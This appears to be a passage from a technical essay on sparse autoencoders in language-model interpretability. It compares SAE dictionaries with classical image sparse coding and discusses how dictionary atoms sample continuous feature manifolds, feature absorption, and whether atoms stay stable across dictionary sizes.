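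The encoder may explain much of that result. A ReLU latent fires when the input's projection onto its encoder direction passes a threshold. A point of length 2 at 60 degrees from that direction has the same projection as a point of length 1 along it, so the latent cannot respond only to a narrow range of angles at every length. With ideal codes, finer sampling would still lower the penalty, because changing the length scales all the weights equally. TopK compares latents on the same input, so length matters much less, and TopK SAEs may sample such curves more finely. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes.

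Their evidence from trained networks is mixed. Densely sampled curves should produce atoms with very similar neighbours, but few atoms in the Gemma Scope SAEs had them. In one of those SAEs, the closest pairs each included a dead latent. An SAE trained on InceptionV1 had many more close neighbours, though some may have been duplicates.

The frequency estimates don't settle the question either. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, latent firing frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives the exponent as −(1+α), which would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Splitting and absorption also change how often latents fire, so neither estimate of α is reliable for the underlying features.

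Continued growth in the number of learned features is also weak evidence of a continuous quantity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs trained on small networks whose task had a limited number of meaningful features. The feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept rising at every size tested if the penalty was weak.

### What carries over from images

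Image dictionaries and SAEs share an objective, so findings that follow from that objective should apply to both. One example is that larger dictionaries sample a continuous range more finely. Findings that depend on the structure of photographs need separate evidence from language models.

Larger dictionaries also gain new types of atom in both fields, but the image researchers compared populations of shapes, while Leask and colleagues compared individual atoms. New shapes in an image dictionary are therefore little help in predicting how many latents from a smaller SAE will reappear in a larger one.

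Images have known symmetries that text lacks. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the side gives an equally plausible photograph, so shifting every atom the same way gives an equally good dictionary, apart from effects at the patch border. Researchers can therefore predict that the atoms' exact positions will be somewhat arbitrary. Many quantities in text also have landmarks, such as the seven days of the week or the digits of a year, that could keep atoms in place as the dictionary grows. Text features may therefore move less than image results suggest.

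Vision researchers can also compare their models with recordings from cells. Rentzeperis and colleagues found that their atoms favored vertical orientations, and visual cortex shows a similar preference. These recordings support only types of receptive field, however, not particular atoms. Interpretability researchers have no independent recordings of a language model's features, but they can change any activation and rerun the model. This gives them a more direct test of what a direction does than physiologists usually have.

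Image models also usually infer each code iteratively, and competition between atoms selects the one closest in angle at any contrast. A one-pass ReLU encoder cannot do this, so an image dictionary might use many atoms to cover a range for which a ReLU SAE learns only a few axes.

Concepts in text often form the hierarchies that lead to absorption, but edge orientations do not, because an edge at 10 degrees is not a kind of edge at 20 degrees. The image studies were therefore unlikely to reveal absorption, and the lack of reports of it in those studies is no reason to expect that it will not occur in SAEs.

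SAE researchers make fairly limited claims about this tradition. Bhalla and colleagues describe SAEs as instances of sparse coding and cite Olshausen and Field for the underlying model. They also point out that neurons in visual cortex divide up the range of edge angles and that place cells divide up space. They therefore predict that if networks use the same strategy, many localized features should represent each manifold. They test this prediction on Llama and do not treat cortex as evidence for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also notes that SAEs and classical sparse coding share a mathematical template, but warns against treating an SAE's atoms as the one true set of features.

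### Arbitrary atoms, fixed subspaces and arbitrary samples

When atoms change between dictionaries, researchers can draw three conclusions. The most pessimistic is that the atoms are arbitrary, so another dictionary could use unrelated directions in unrelated parts of the space. A milder one is that the data determine a subspace but not the atoms within it, as when two features always occur together. The mildest is that the data determine the curve, and only the sample points along it are arbitrary. Each atom then still has a meaning, such as "edges near 20 degrees", and the atoms in a larger dictionary cover narrower ranges centred on different angles.

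The evidence is hard to reconcile with fully arbitrary atoms, because many atoms recur across dictionary sizes and seeds, and Bhalla and colleagues found agreement on whole manifolds even where individual features differed. They suggest that unstable features arise because several sets of axes, or several ways of dividing up a manifold, can represent the same geometry. The first explanation corresponds to a fixed subspace and the second to arbitrary sampling. The repeatable subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found are compatible with both. Neither obviously explains the many unstable latents that respond to fragments of spelling, which have no natural continuous range.

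A curve that winds through many dimensions can help show whether dictionaries of different sizes sample the same curve at different points or share only the subspace it spans, because most directions in that subspace point away from the curve. A circle around the origin is a poor test because every direction in its plane points to somewhere on the circle. If only the sampling is arbitrary, atoms from all the dictionaries should lie close to the winding curve, with peak responses at different positions and narrower ranges in the larger dictionary. If only the subspace is fixed, many atoms should point away from the curve and respond at several separate places along it. Researchers could test this on existing SAEs of two sizes by comparing where each atom responds most strongly.
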